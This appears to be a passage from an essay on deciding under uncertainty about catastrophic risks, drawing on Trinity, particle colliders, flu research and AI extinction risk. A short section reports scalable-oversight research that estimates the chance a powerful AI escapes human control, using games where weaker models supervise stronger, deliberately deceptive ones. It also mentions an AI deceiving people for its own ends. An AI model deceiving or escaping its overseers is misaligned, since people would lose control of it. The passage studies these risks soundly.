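| The risk is substantial if ... | Result for 0.01%, 6.25% and 66% |
|---|---|
| at least one member of the set exceeds 1% | Substantial |
| every member exceeds 1% | Not substantial |
| a weighted middle exceeds 1% | Substantial with equal weights (24%) |
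| every member exceeds 1%, but if only some do, there is no answer | Indeterminate |
| it exceeds 1% on the estimates that the stakes require us to consider | Depends on the stakes and on which estimates the developer trusts |

The first test is cautious, but a single pessimist can make almost any new technology count as a substantial risk. Under the second, one strong optimist is enough for any risk to count as insubstantial. The second test might suit a criminal trial, where doubts should favour the defendant, but it is less suitable for deciding whether to expose everyone to the risk.

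Combining the three estimates keeps any one of them from deciding the answer alone. Their plain average is 24%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 2.3%. Even if the developer put 90% of the weight on the optimist's figure, 9% on the moderate one and 1% on the pessimist's, the average would be 1.2%. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest, Bates multiplied the uncertain probabilities of each step and got a best estimate of about 1.6%, but warned that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Bates preferred to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. That may be a fairer summary of what we believe, but someone calculating expected deaths still needs the mean.

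On the fourth reading, whether the risk is substantial has no definite answer, just as there may be no definite answer to whether a man of middling height is tall. "Substantial" would clearly apply if all three estimates were above 1% and clearly not apply if all three were below, but neither is the case here. This seems the most accurate description of what the developer knows. However, a jury has to return a verdict and the developer has to decide whether to release the system, so they need a further rule for cases without a definite answer.

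The decision theorist Brian Hill has proposed a rule that lets the size of the credal set depend on the decision. Someone who trusts the 0.01% estimate most could use it alone to decide whether a routine internal check is worth an afternoon's work. A decision with higher stakes requires more confidence, so the person must also consider estimates that seem less plausible. Under a similar but older rule, which Elga attributes to Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, people score each probability function for reliability, ignore those that score too low, and choose the option with the best worst case under the rest.

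This reflects how people often behave. A parent may trust a half-remembered recipe for a family dinner, but will check the ingredients before feeding a child with a severe allergy. With extinction, the stakes are about as high as they can be, so the developer has to consider every estimate that is at all credible. Combined with a cautious rule, Hill's approach then gives the same result as the first test. The result also depends on which claim requires confidence, because with all three estimates included, neither a developer who says the risk is below 1% nor a prosecutor who says it is above 1% can be confident.

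The choice of test would not matter if the threshold were low enough. With a threshold of one in a million, even the optimist's estimate is a hundred times the threshold, so the risk counts as substantial under all five tests.

### Elga's pair of bets

All this assumes that a reasonable person can have imprecise beliefs, but Elga argues that a perfectly rational person cannot. His argument uses two bets on some claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. With bet A, you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false. With bet B, you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false. Someone offers you A and then B. You know from the start that both offers are coming, you learn nothing about H in between, and you care only about the money.

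If your probability for H is *x*, the expected gains are

A: −10*x* + 15(1 − *x*) = 15 − 25*x*

B: 15*x* − 10(1 − *x*) = 25*x* − 10.

Bet A is worth taking if *x* is below 60%, and B is worth taking if *x* is above 40%. Every number meets at least one of these conditions, so a person with a single probability will take at least one bet.

Now suppose your probability is a range from 10% to 80%. The expected gain then ranges from −$5 to $12.50 for A, and from −$7.50 to $10 for B. It seems reasonable to turn down either bet. But together they guarantee a gain of $5 whatever the weather, which someone who refuses both gives up.

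Elga considers several ways to prevent this and rejects them all. You could bet according to the midpoint of your range, 45%. But then $45 would be exactly what you'd pay for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, which is as arbitrary as a sharp belief of 45%. You could narrow your range to 60–80% after refusing A, so that B becomes attractive. But then putting on a raincoat would also be a reason to expect rain.

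Or you could keep your beliefs and follow a rule that anyone who has refused A must accept B. Elga replies that B offers the same money on the same terms whether or not you were offered A. If you care only about money, it is hard to see why you should have to accept B after refusing A but not if A had never been offered. He concludes that rational people have sharp probabilities, though he allows that they may reach different ones from the same evidence. The experts who disagree about AI could therefore all be rational in Elga's sense.

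One reply is that some rules for imprecise beliefs do recommend taking the bets. Someone who follows the maxmin rule and thinks ahead will see that after accepting A, the worst case is a loss of $5 without B and a gain of $5 with it. After refusing A, the worst case is a loss of $7.50 with B and no loss without it. The choice is therefore between taking both bets and taking neither, and taking both is better. Several philosophers made this point, including Chandler in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* and Bradley and Steele in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014). Bradley and Steele also think that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga conceded that the maxmin rule escapes his argument, but noted that people who follow it will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

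Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, shows that this forward-looking reply works only for rules that determine what you will do next. If a rule permits you either to accept or to refuse B, you cannot predict your own choice when deciding about A. Mahtani also argues that people with imprecise probabilities bet in unstable, unpredictable ways, which undermines the reply for maxmin and similar rules too. She thinks there may still be an answer to this stronger argument, but not an easy one.

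Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's argument fails if an imprecise belief is a vague one. This reply might work because refusing both bets is a mistake however we make the vague belief precise. So it can be clear that you should have taken one of the bets even though it is unclear which.

The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both offers, because nobody has to use the same probability in two separate decisions. This is hard to believe of someone who knows that both offers are coming. In practice, though, the lesson may be about how to make decisions rather than what to believe. If a government agency is considering two projects, one that is worthwhile if AI turns out to be dangerous and one that is worthwhile if it doesn't, it should evaluate them together. It can then keep its imprecise beliefs without missing a guaranteed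 gain.

### Beliefs that evidence cannot move

Another objection is that a wide enough credal set may never get any narrower. Imagine a coin about which you know nothing, and a set with a member for every possible opinion about its bias. You toss it 100 times and get 90 heads. One member of the set started out as if it had already recorded one head and 10,000 tails. Its probability of heads on the next toss is now

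(1 + 90) / (10,001 + 100) ≈ 0.9%.

More extreme members give even lower figures, and others give figures close to 100%. After any finite number of tosses, the range still covers everything between zero and one.

The developer's set does not have this problem, since three alarming test results would raise all of its estimates above 1%. For sets that do, the obvious solution is to leave out estimates that respond too little to evidence. In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis calls this ad hoc. He adds that even less resistant estimates can cause trouble when the available evidence is weak, as it is for most questions about the distant future. A reasonable sceptic might doubt the first study, several further studies and even a systematic review of them.

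Leaving out stubborn members also means choosing where the range ends, and those endpoints may be as arbitrary as a single number. If nothing justifies 6.25% rather than 6.3%, it is hard to see what would justify a range from exactly 0.01% to exactly 66%. Moving the endpoints can also change the result. If the developer rejects strong optimism as unreasonable, as Cappelen and colleagues do, only 6.25% and 66% remain, and the risk is substantial by all five tests.

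Defenders can answer that the boundary of the range is vague. Mogensen mentions sets in which membership comes in degrees, so that 0.01% might partly belong. Lewis suspects that this leads back to a single number, because anyone with degrees of membership could use them as weights and take an average. Defenders can also answer, more modestly, that an imprecise belief still involves fewer arbitrary choices than a precise one. Someone who says "somewhere between 1% and 50%, roughly" claims less than someone who says 6.25%, even if the ends of the range are uncertain.

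Joyce's own position faces a more technical difficulty, since he also holds that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy, or closeness to the truth. A scoring rule can measure the accuracy of weather forecasts, for example, and a good rule gives forecasters the best expected score only if they report what they really believe. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use a mathematical theorem to argue that no such rule exists for imprecise beliefs, so Joyce cannot hold both views. A defender of imprecision could give up the idea that accuracy alone makes a belief rational.

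### A best guess that may not last

Lewis would give a single number and add that it is fragile. A 50% estimate for a fair coin is resilient, because another hour of thought will not change it. A 50% estimate of whether economic growth will be good for humanity's distant future is fragile, because a week's reading might move it to 30% or 70%. Knowing which estimates are fragile helps us direct research towards important questions where more work is likely to change our minds. A range does not obviously help with this.

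Lewis also appeals to forecasting. In December 2017 he gave a 10% chance that another European Union country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro by the start of 2019. He knew little about the politics of the 27 countries and had spent almost no time on the question. No country scheduled one. Over many such questions, his average error score was about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.5.

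Someone with a range of, say, 5% to 60% for the referendum could not have told whether to take an even-money bet against it. Betting on Lewis's quick guess would have made money. This is good evidence that people often know more than they can justify, and that refusing to give a number can waste useful information.

It is weaker evidence about extinction, where forecasters have no comparable past cases and cannot check their answers. Lewis answers that political forecasting also involves long chains of guesswork, such as judging what a rumour about an unhappy president means for his chief of staff's job. That is true, but political forecasters can learn from their mistakes about rumours.

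The two approaches differ less in practice than they seem to. A developer that reports "6%, but a month's work could move this to 1% or 30%" tells the public nearly as much as one that reports a range. The choice of approach matters when the developer has to act before doing that work. If its estimate is 6%, however fragile, the risk is substantial because 6% exceeds the 1% threshold, whereas a developer with a range that includes the threshold has to apply one of the five tests.

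### When proceeding and stopping are both allowed

Mogensen defends a rule for acting on imprecise beliefs without choosing a weight or focusing on the worst case. Under the maximality rule, you should prefer option *f* to option *g* if and only if

E_P[u(f)] > E_P[u(g)] for every P in C,

where E_P[u(f)] is the expected utility of *f* according to *P*. An option is permissible if no alternative beats it on every member of the set.

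Mogensen applies this to charity. The Against Malaria Foundation can save a child's life for several thousand dollars, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to give a seriously ill child a special experience, such as spending a day as Batman's sidekick. Saving a life may also affect population growth, technology, the environment and ultimately the chance of human extinction, and nobody knows whether the overall effect is good or bad. If even a tiny change in extinction risk outweighs the immediate benefits, a reasonable credal set will probably include a member on which Make-A-Wish does more good. An impartial donor who follows the maximality rule may therefore give to either, even though saving a life seems obviously better.

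Mogensen is inclined to think that the malaria charity really is better. He claims only that the maximality rule is too plausible to dismiss, and that he knows of no better theory that takes our ignorance seriously. Lewis sees the result as a reason to reject the approach, because one member of the set can block a comparison that all the others support.

The same thing happens with AI. Suppose survival without the new system has a value of 1, extinction a value of 0, and survival with the system a value of 1.05. Stopping carries no risk in this example. The developer can also proceed slowly, which halves the chance of extinction but reduces the value of survival with the system to 1.02.

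| Chance of doom if the developer proceeds | Proceed | Proceed slowly | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.050 | 1.020 | 1.000 |
| 6.25% | 0.984 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| 66% | 0.361 | 0.685 | 1.000 |

Proceeding is best on the first estimate and stopping is best on the other two, so neither beats the other on all three. The maximality rule permits both. It also permits proceeding slowly, although that is not best on any estimate. A stricter rule, which Mogensen calls the liberal rule, would forbid proceeding slowly because it permits only options that are best on at least one estimate. That may be too strict, since a compromise can be sensible for people who do not know which estimate to believe. Mogensen adds that the liberal rule forbids the common choices in Ellsberg's experiment, while maximality permits them.

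Better information about the benefits would rarely help. If the developer must either proceed or stop, the maximality rule requires stopping only if success would make the future less than about 0.01% better. It requires proceeding only if success would make the future nearly three times as good. Between those thresholds, the rule permits either choice.

The rule can also permit each step in a sequence of choices that is bad overall, as it does with Elga's bets. A developer might start building, accept some of the danger and expense, and then stop before gaining any benefit. The rule could permit both decisions, but the result is worse on every estimate than never starting. The developer can avoid this by choosing a whole plan in advance, including what would make it stop.

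A developer that cites maximality to defend its decision to proceed shows at most that the decision is not irrational given its aims and beliefs. Other people also bear the risk, and they may want a better justification than the fact that nobody could prove the alternative was better. A government that bans the system could offer the same defense to patients whom the system might have cured.

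## The first nuclear test: when the safety argument itself may be wrong

A very low estimate of a catastrophic risk usually relies on an argument, which may contain a mistake. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb faced this problem in 1942, when one of them asked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

### What the physicists feared

At a meeting of about eight physicists in Berkeley, California, Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy nuclei, but its heat can also make light nuclei fuse, which releases more energy. Air is mostly nitrogen. If the bomb made nitrogen nuclei fuse, and each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause others, the reaction might spread around the world.

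J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men concluded they needed more experiments. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, another physicist at the meeting, calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, since their electric charges push them apart. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding this "incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski later did a more detailed calculation at Los Alamos. Bethe told Horgan that by the first test, Trinity, on July 16, 1945, he had no doubts about the atmosphere and worried only that the bomb would fizzle.

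But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Wiescher and Langanke think the physicists could not yet rule out ignition. Three months after Trinity, Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test because the physicists then had to extrapolate further from known facts. James Conant, who watched the explosion, saw a flash so much longer and brighter than he expected that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

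The best-known calculation is a report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote in August 1946, over a year after the test. Häggström mistakenly treats its cautious ending as a warning that the project had before Trinity. Konopinski and Teller apparently also wrote an unpublished report in 1943, but it is unclear how closely its reasoning matched that of the later one.

The 1946 argument relies on the fact that a fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it. Very hot air loses energy as X-rays, which escape because the atmosphere is transparent to them. The three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger, in one version of the calculation by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react every time they collide. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which the physicists called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter,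 but only bombs much larger than any then planned could reach the most worrying temperatures.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But it acknowledged a remote possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way, and called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. It also warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination.

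In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a new accelerator to measure the fusion of nitrogen and found it less likely than Konopinski and his colleagues had assumed. The safety argument was right, but the measurement that best supported it came years after the decision to go ahead with the test.

### Compton's three in a million

Compton is said to have set a limit on the risk before anyone calculated it. The story comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* retells her account, in which Compton decided that the project should proceed only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. The calculated figure supposedly came out slightly lower.

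There are good reasons to doubt that anyone did such a calculation. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Bethe had earlier written that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton. Kent replies that Compton probably did say what Buck reported, because he never corrected the article even though it made him look willing to gamble with humanity. That seems plausible, although Compton died only three years after the article appeared. He may have remembered a real limit and wrongly believed that someone had done a calculation to go with it.

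Later writers disagree on the number. Horgan gives it as one in three million, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper about supervising AI, gives it as three in 100,000, ninety times as high. Bethe's own wording changed too. Time reported him telling a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", which could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. In the 1970s he wrote that there had been "no chance whatever" of it.

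Even if the story is partly invented, setting the limit first is sensible. People who choose a limit after seeing the result can easily choose one that the result satisfies. Kent recommends agreeing on acceptable risks well before an experiment and including people with no stake in it in the debate. The limit would also make the trade-off explicit. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

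But a limit set in advance can go out of date. Compton told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, so he was weighing the danger against the prospect of a German bomb. Germany surrendered ten weeks before Trinity, which removed one of the main reasons for accepting the chance of igniting the atmosphere, though the chance itself had not changed.

Comparing a calculation with so low a limit is also a problem because the calculation itself may be wrong. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the physicists made a serious mistake, a result just under three in a million does not show that the risk is that low.

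### What a safety calculation leaves out

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The first term covers the case where the argument is sound, and the second covers the case where it is flawed. A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound.

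Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw in the argument, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if there is one. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Doing the same with Compton's story, a calculated risk of 2.9 in a million would become about 3.9 in a million, which is over his limit.

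The chance that the safety calculation is wrong may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who know that lives are at stake, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. These rates are only a rough guide, since physicists checking whether a test could cause a catastrophe may be more careful, and many mistakes in a paper do not affect its conclusion.

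The mistake may be in the arithmetic, the underlying theory or the model of the particular situation. An arithmetic error caused the loss of a spacecraft on its way to Mars in 1999, when one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old because the theory of his time did not include the heat produced by radioactive decay. Los Alamos made a modelling error in 1954, when its designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons. They understood the relevant physics but had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

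The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The next table keeps the calculated risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| One in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| One in a thousand | About 1 in a million |
| One in ten | About 1 in 10,000 |

The total therefore depends mostly on a number missing from the safety report. The formula is useful mainly for showing that an impressive calculation cannot settle the question alone.

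In general, a mistake could just as well make a risk look too high as too low, but an estimate of one in a billion has very little room to fall and a great deal to rise. Ord and colleagues also accept that their own argument may be wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that we should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% raises the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

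A more serious worry is that this reasoning could rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel out. This answer works for pencils but is less helpful for an experiment when someone has described how it could cause a disaster, because there is usually no comparable account of how not doing the experiment could cause one.

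### Particle colliders and cosmic rays

Physicists had to make such an argument again before Brookhaven National Laboratory started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that the collisions would create a black hole, or would shift empty space into a more stable state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. Others feared "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter.

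In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues gave theoretical reasons to dismiss all three scenarios. A strangelet disaster, for example, would require strange matter to be stable, to last even in tiny lumps, to have a negative charge and to form in such collisions. The reviewers thought each of these unlikely.

Their other argument was that nature has already done the experiment. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been colliding for billions of years. About 10^47 comparable collisions have happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now, and RHIC would add about 2 × 10^11. If such collisions could destabilise space, one of the earlier ones would very probably have done so. The reviewers put the chance that RHIC would do it at no more than

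2 × 10^11 / 10^47 = 2 × 10^−36.

For evidence about strangelets, physicists looked at the Moon, where about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei have occurred without turning it into strange matter. This evidence is valuable because it does not require physicists to understand everything that happens in a collision, and a mistake in the theory of strangelets would not change the observation that the Moon has survived.

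The argument from cosmic rays works only if natural collisions are similar enough to the artificial ones. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving fast and might break up, while two beams meeting head-on could leave one nearly at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Strangelets from these collisions would end up in new stars and make them explode, and astronomers see only a few such explosions per galaxy in a thousand years. They concluded that the risk from RHIC was below two in a billion per year. But this argument fails if strangelets decay before they reach a star but last long enough to do harm on Earth.

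Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the group's reasoning. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the group was trying to rule out. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning in 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years. Even if collisions often destroyed planets, anyone left to study the question would live on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with evidence about when planets formed, and still found that the risk was less than one in a trillion per year.

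Kent argues that the physicists misjudged what their numbers meant. Dar's group's main limit came to two in 100 million over ten years, which allows for up to 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. Kent doubts that any government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. Jaffe's group at first described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the group removed the remark and said it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. These figures are upper limits, not estimates, and the true risk may well be zero. But if physicists offer a limit as sufficient reassurance, Kent is right to ask whether we would accept a risk of that size.

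In their 2008 safety study for the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave several arguments, so that if one failed, another would still apply. They argued that any microscopic black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it did not, it should keep its electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made similar black holes that got stuck inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth has survived. If that reasoning also fails, black holes able to destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed the very old, dense stars that astronomers observe.

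Someone who doubts one of these arguments still has the others. In the earlier example, adding a second argument with the same one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed reduces the chance that both are flawed to one in a million, if the two are independent. The total risk then falls from about one in a million to about two in a billion. But if there is a one-in-10,000 chance that a single mistake undermines both arguments, the total risk cannot fall much below one in ten million. Kent warns that the collider arguments overlap in this way, because physicists need some theory to interpret the evidence from the Moon and stars.

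Ord and colleagues thought that the CERN study should not settle the question. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the study had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no justification for assuming this. Jaffe's group in effect offered one when they wrote that the loopholes in the cosmic-ray arguments would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. This is a strong reply, since finding a hole in a safety argument is different from finding a danger. A physicist could reasonably put the chance of disaster given a flaw well below 0.15%, but would still struggle to defend the extremely small overall probabilities that some physicists have mentioned, because it is hard to be that sure of anything, including one's own arithmetic. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*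 (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk, put the chance of a black-hole disaster below 10^−40.

### No small number to correct

The formula makes less difference when the calculated risk is already high. Ord and colleagues note that a possible flaw might change 10% to 10.001%, which hardly matters. The formula therefore adds little to the forecaster's 5% estimate for the planned AI system, but it does affect the engineer's 0.01%. Suppose the engineer has an argument for this figure, and without it we would put the risk at 5%, as the typical AI researcher does. If the argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, the total risk is about 0.5%. With a 20% chance, it is just over 1%, which crosses the developer's threshold. The formula can also lower an estimate. With the same 20% chance of a flaw and the same 5% fallback, the safety researcher's 90% falls to about 73%.

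A 20% chance of a flaw would be far too high an estimate for the collider physicists' safety argument, but it is not unreasonable for an argument about advanced AI. Konopinski and his colleagues could compare energy gained with energy lost, using physics that others had tested, whereas AI developers have no accepted theory for choosing which quantities to compare.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes this as a difference of degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials either, and decision-makers have to work with rough expert judgements. That is a good answer to anyone who would ignore the risk from AI until someone can calculate it. But the *Challenger* engineers knew which part might fail and had seen damage to it after earlier flights, so their judgement rested on more evidence than most estimates of extinction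 do.

AI also has nothing like the evidence from cosmic rays, which is reassuring because many natural collisions are more energetic than any in a collider. Earlier AI systems, by contrast, are mostly less capable than the next one. The bomb designers faced a similar difficulty. Wiescher and Langanke note that each large increase in the weapons' power reduced the estimated safety margin.

Häggström compares the end of the 1946 report with OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and added that the risks needed further research. The wording is similar, but OpenAI made a weaker kind of argument, because it relied on the model's failures in tests and could be overturned by a different test or a better model.

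In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Tegmark and other researchers propose estimating a comparable figure for AI, the "Compton constant", which they define as the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control. They start with simple games in which weaker AI models try to supervise stronger ones. For one gap in ability, they estimate that supervision would succeed 9.4% of the time in a war game and 51.7% of the time in a debate, where a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. They hope that more realistic games will give a usable estimate of the risk.

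They also point out that developers may have to succeed repeatedly. If the risk of losing control is 1% each month, the chance of still being in control falls to about 50% in less than six years.

The main objection to such a calculation is that it has no settled basis. When physicists were unsure about nitrogen, they knew what to measure and built a machine to measure it, but researchers do not agree on which games resemble the supervision of a superhuman AI, and the two games above give very different answers. The models in these games behave deceptively because the researchers tell them to, which may be a poor guide to an AI that deceives people for its own reasons. The calculation would also need an estimate of how likely a loss of control is to lead to extinction.

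Calculating the risk could still be worthwhile, because a developer that publishes its assumptions lets critics challenge them specifically. The danger is that the developer reports only the result. Suppose it calculates a risk of one in a million, but its argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 5% if the argument is flawed. The total risk is then about 0.25%, or 2,500 times the published figure. Several people have proposed limits for the risk from AI, but a developer could claim to meet almost any of them if it counted only the risk it had calculated.

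## Disputed virus experiments: whether expert disagreement makes a risk substantial

An official with a single safety calculation has to judge how likely that calculation is to be wrong. This is harder when experts publish contradictory calculations. In 2014 and 2015, scientists argued over whether experiments with influenza viruses might start a pandemic. Both sides used the same accident records, but their estimates differed by a factor of about 40 million.

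### Two calculations from the same records

At the time of the dispute, H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between humans. In 2012 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, published experiments creating versions that spread through the air between ferrets. Selgelid (2016) explains in *Gain-of-Function Research* that the teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could naturally evolve into a virus that spreads between people. Supporters hoped the results would help health agencies spot a dangerous strain early and prepare vaccines. Critics feared that a virus might escape, or that someone might misuse the published findings.

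Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the chance of an escape by multiplying two numbers. US laboratories had reported four accidental infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Models put the chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak at 5% to 60%, so the chance of a pandemic is between

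0.2% × 5% = 0.01% and 0.2% × 60% ≈ 0.1%

for each laboratory in each year. Records from one US research institute suggested a higher rate, about one infection for every 100 years of full-time work. This gives 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year. The two ranges have different units and cannot be merged. On the second set of records, a laboratory with ten full-time workers would have a 0.5% to 6% chance of starting a pandemic each year.

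Lipsitch and Inglesby put the death toll of such a pandemic at 2 million to 1.4 billion. The lower figure seems to be a mistake, because they assume that at least 24% of seven billion people would catch the virus and at least 1% of those would die, which comes to about 17 million deaths. Their lowest expected toll, 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year, fits the 17 million figure better.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier answered that these averages ignored the precautions in his own laboratory. He reduced the estimate step by step to less than one escape in 33 billion years. His multiplication is correct, so the gap comes from the factors he chose. The last column of the table gives the objections from Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015).

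| Fouchier's step | Reduces the risk by a factor of | Basis | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only viral infections (there were none), and only ten workers | 14 | Accident records | Treats zero infections as better evidence than it is |
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | Assumption | "Arbitrary" |
| Vaccinated workers | 3 | Vaccine studies | Many laboratories in the records already vaccinated their staff |
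| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | Drug studies | Someone must notice the exposure |
| Treated workers give off less virus | 100 | Assumption, citing several studies | 5 to 8 is more likely, and only after prompt treatment |
| Quarantine | 100 | Contacts fall from about 100 to one or none | Someone must notice the exposure |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not humans | 2 | Ferret experiments | Conflicts with the purpose of the research |

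On the first step, Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that zero accidents in 2,044 laboratory-years does not show that the rate is below one in 2,044. When no accidents have been observed, the usual 95% upper limit is three divided by the number of observations, which here is about 0.15% per laboratory-year. That is only slightly below the 0.2% that Fouchier wanted to replace. The true limit is higher, because many of the 2,044 laboratory-years did not involve viruses.

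A bigger problem is that three of the factors (5, 100 and 100) represent measures that depend largely on someone noticing the exposure. Multiplied together, they reduce the risk 50,000-fold. But if workers miss one exposure in ten, and none of these measures helps in those cases, the measures can reduce the risk at most tenfold, however well they work otherwise. This change alone shortens the estimated time between escapes from 33 billion years to about 7 million. If we also drop the adjusted starting rate and the assumed factor of ten for better equipment, the estimate becomes about one escape in 50,000 years, and the gap between the two sides shrinks from a factor of 40 million to about 60.

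Assuming that one exposure in ten goes unnoticed is not pessimistic. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite a review which found that investigators could not identify a direct cause for most laboratory infections. They also describe three accidents in 2014 at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in which staff sent dangerous material out of secure laboratories because they wrongly thought it was harmless. Better safety cabinets in those laboratories would not have protected people in the laboratories that received the material.

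Fouchier still has a fair point that an average over many laboratories may overstate the danger in an unusually careful one, and his critics agreed that impartial assessors should allow for this. They had also listed reasons why their own figures might be too high, including that a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But this uncertainty also makes the experiments less valuable, since they were supposed to show which natural viruses threaten humans. As Selgelid notes, supporters can reply that anyone who dismisses the benefits for this reason should also lower their estimate of the danger.

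Both calculations are for a single laboratory. According to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, 14 laboratories were doing research of this kind in 2017. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, those laboratories would together have about a 1.4% to 13% chance of starting a pandemic over ten years. Fouchier replies that natural influenza pandemics have occurred about every thirty years and are a much greater threat. That matters for whether the research is justified, but the additional risk from laboratories can still be substantial even if the natural risk is greater.

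### What the US government did

On October 17, 2014, the U.S. Government (2014) paused funding for selected experiments with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015) attributes the pause to accidents at government laboratories and an existing controversy. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger abilities. Lipsitch and Inglesby's article appeared two months after the pause and Fouchier's answer a month later, so officials were not choosing between those two estimates.

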